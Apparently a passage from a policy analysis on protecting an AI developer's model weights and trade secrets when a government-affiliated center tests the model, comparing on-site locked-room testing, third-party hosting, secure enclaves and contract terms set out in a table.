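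The framework should cover contractors that store or host AI for the department, which seems to include Calder. But it concerns AI that the Pentagon acquires, and the Pentagon would only be borrowing Larkfield's model. The department must also weigh the costs of security requirements against their benefits, according to the summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. It might reasonably choose a lower level of security for a borrowed model than the model's owner would. A companion provision called for a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days and a report on threats and defenses by August 31, 2026, according to the machine-written summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025).

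Larkfield could use a voluntary standard in the meantime. In 2024, RAND researchers described five security levels for model weights. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. An agreement could name a level and let Larkfield's security staff inspect Calder before the weights are delivered. The highest level may not be achievable yet, and a developer should check whether its own servers meet it before demanding it from Calder.

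### Testing without a transfer

It is safest for Larkfield not to copy the weights at all. Calder's testers could bring their questions to a locked room at Larkfield's offices, where the model would run on machines with no outside connection. When they finished, they would take away or destroy every disk that had held the questions. The weights would stay in the building, and Larkfield would have no record of the test.

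This arrangement moves some of the risk to the government. The department would have to approve the room for classified work, which could take months, and search the machines for hidden recording equipment. The testers would also need to know that they had the right model. Larkfield could give them a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the weights that would change if anyone altered a single number. The testers could compare it with the hash of the version Larkfield later released. But any further training would change the hash, so a mismatch would not prove Larkfield had cheated.

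A third party could also host the test, as Amazon did for the nuclear weapons agency's tests of Claude. Larkfield would still be sending out a copy of the weights, but to a company whose business includes protecting classified systems. Larkfield would have to check whether that company was building a competing model.

Technology could also protect both sides' secrets, which is the aim of CAISI's work with OpenMined. One technique is a secure enclave, a part of a chip that keeps data encrypted and isolated even from the computer's owner. Larkfield would send in its weights and Calder its questions, both encrypted. Each side would first inspect the test program, and the chip would prove that it was running that exact program. The enclave would then release only the results that both sides had agreed on, such as the number of successful attacks.

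An enclave works well for a fixed list of questions, but it is harder to use when testers read an answer, change their approach and try again, because every answer they read is information leaving the enclave. Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in earlier enclaves. The department would probably want a lot of evidence that the enclave is secure before it put classified questions on a machine in Larkfield's building. Calculating directly on encrypted data would avoid the need to trust the chip, but it is still far too slow for a model of this size.

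For this test, Larkfield should offer the locked room first and propose the third-party cloud if the department refuses. Sending the weights to Calder makes sense only if the testers need to alter the model in ways that neither arrangement allows, or if the department will not let anyone else host the questions. Larkfield would then need terms such as these:

| What Larkfield fears | Rule that helps | Extra term needed |
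|---|---|---|
| Calder or its university uses the secrets to compete | FAR bars the center from competing, but not the university | University signs and promises no use beyond the test, including in research |
| Testers take the design to a rival | Defend Trade Secrets Act covers misuse of secrets, but seldom stops a job move | Only one or two people see the code; paid waiting period; immediate report of job offers |
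| Calder's staff disclose secrets | Trade Secrets Act does not cover most of them; theft law requires intent | Personal agreements that Larkfield can enforce, including with administrators |
| Officials copy the model or put it to use | Trade Secrets Act punishes disclosure, but does not clearly limit use | Department signs; no copies or operational use; fixed date for destruction |
| Someone requests the weights as a public record | Exemption for confidential business information | Written assurance of confidentiality; weights stay out of agency files |
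| A published report reveals secrets | Agency decides what to publish | Two weeks to request narrow redactions, with no veto over the conclusion |
| Outsiders steal the weights | Defense clause requires "all reasonable steps" from support contractors | Named security level; slow outgoing connections; inspection before delivery |
| Larkfield learns of a theft too late | Defense clause requires notice of use within 30 days | Notice of any suspected break-in within hours |
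| Nobody can pay for the loss | Direct right to sue, if the government supplied marked data | Same right in Larkfield's own contract; insurance; government cover for larger losses |
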